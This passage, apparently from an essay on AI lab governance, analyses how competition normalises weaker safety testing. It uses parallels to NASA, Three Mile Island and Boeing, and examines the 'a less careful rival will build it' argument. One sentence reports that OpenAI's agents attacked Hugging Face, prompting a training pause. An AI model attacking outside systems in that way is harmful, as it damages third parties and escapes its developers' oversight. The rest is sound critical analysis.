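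Barkett and colleagues describe four mechanisms behind this kind of drift.

| Mechanism | Historical example | Counterpart at AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure: those who urge caution have to prove the danger | NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times | Tests that might delay a release look like obstacles |
| False assurance: people treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety | Flights survived damage to the O-rings | Each model released without catastrophe makes stricter tests harder to argue for |
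| Structural secrecy: warnings don't reach those who could act on them | Staff at Three Mile Island handled small faults informally, without reporting them | Safety staff, product staff and executives work apart |
| Weaker oversight: inspectors come to rely on the company they inspect | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the aviation regulator | Labs write, run and enforce their own tests |

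A record of releases without a disaster can give false assurance. If each of 20 releases had a 5% chance of causing a disaster, there would still be a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none did. Such a record is even less reassuring for AI because each new model is more capable than those before it.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how competition can start a gradual decline in safety standards. When Airbus announced a rival aircraft, Boeing modified its old 737 because designing a new plane would have been slower and more expensive. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push the nose down. It then made the software more powerful and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable at the time. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, after faulty sensor data triggered the software.

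The formula for a developer's shortfall can illustrate how a norm carries the drift further. Suppose the standard is ten weeks of testing, and competition leads a lab to fall one week short at each release. If nothing goes wrong, nine weeks becomes the new standard, and the lab tests for eight weeks the next time. By the fifth release, it tests for five weeks. If its competitors then disappeared, the lab would meet its standard, but that standard would be five weeks.

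This makes it harder to interpret what happens when a rival leaves the market. If testing doesn't recover, norms seem to be the cause, but competition may have lowered the standard in the first place. Even without that pressure, it might take an accident or an outside regulator to restore the original standard.

Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has weaknesses. They chose three disasters that investigators had documented thoroughly, so the cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. Engineers can inspect an O-ring, but it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behaviour is a warning. AI labs also talk about these dangers far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. The employees who spoke to Mills had noticed the dangers, but in all three disasters people had also raised concerns and been overruled.

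The hardest problem is telling drift from learning, since a lab may drop a test because it has found a better one. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether changes to safety policies come after new information about safety, which would point to learning, or after moves by competitors, which would point to drift.

The record so far is mixed. Anthropic explained its decision to drop its promise to pause mainly by what its competitors might do, which looks like drift. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, however, the company paused training and began to rewrite its safety framework. That looks like learning, because an organisation that had fully normalised such incidents would have treated the attack as another acceptable fault.

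### The belief that someone worse will build it anyway

Many developers justify going ahead by saying that a less careful rival would otherwise do so first. The volunteers who built the deepfake tool said something similar, and Anthropic made a version of this argument when it changed its policy. In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that talk of a race can create one. In a stag hunt, such talk could be enough to make a lab stop being cautious.

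The belief is partly a forecast, and it is often right. For example, other developers replicated GPT-2 within months. But whether the forecast justifies haste depends on who the rival is and how far behind it is. One commenter on the pledge proposal estimated that the labs they considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leader. If so, the leader could spend three more weeks on testing and still be ahead.

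The argument that longer testing might let a less careful developer overtake doesn't apply if the rival is equally careful. Two leading labs also can't both be right that the other is less careful.

People also draw opposite conclusions from the forecast that no company can slow down alone. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* believe this forecast and conclude that governments should help everyone slow down together. A developer who concludes instead that caution is pointless has added the value judgement that it is acceptable to do harm that somebody else would have done. Experiments on markets suggest that how readily people accept this excuse depends on the social norm around them.

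A belief about competition starts as a report and becomes a norm when colleagues accept it as reason enough to hurry without checking whether it is true. One sign of the difference is how a lab reacts when a less careful rival falls further behind. A lab that was really making a forecast would test for longer, while one that wanted an excuse would find another rival to worry about.
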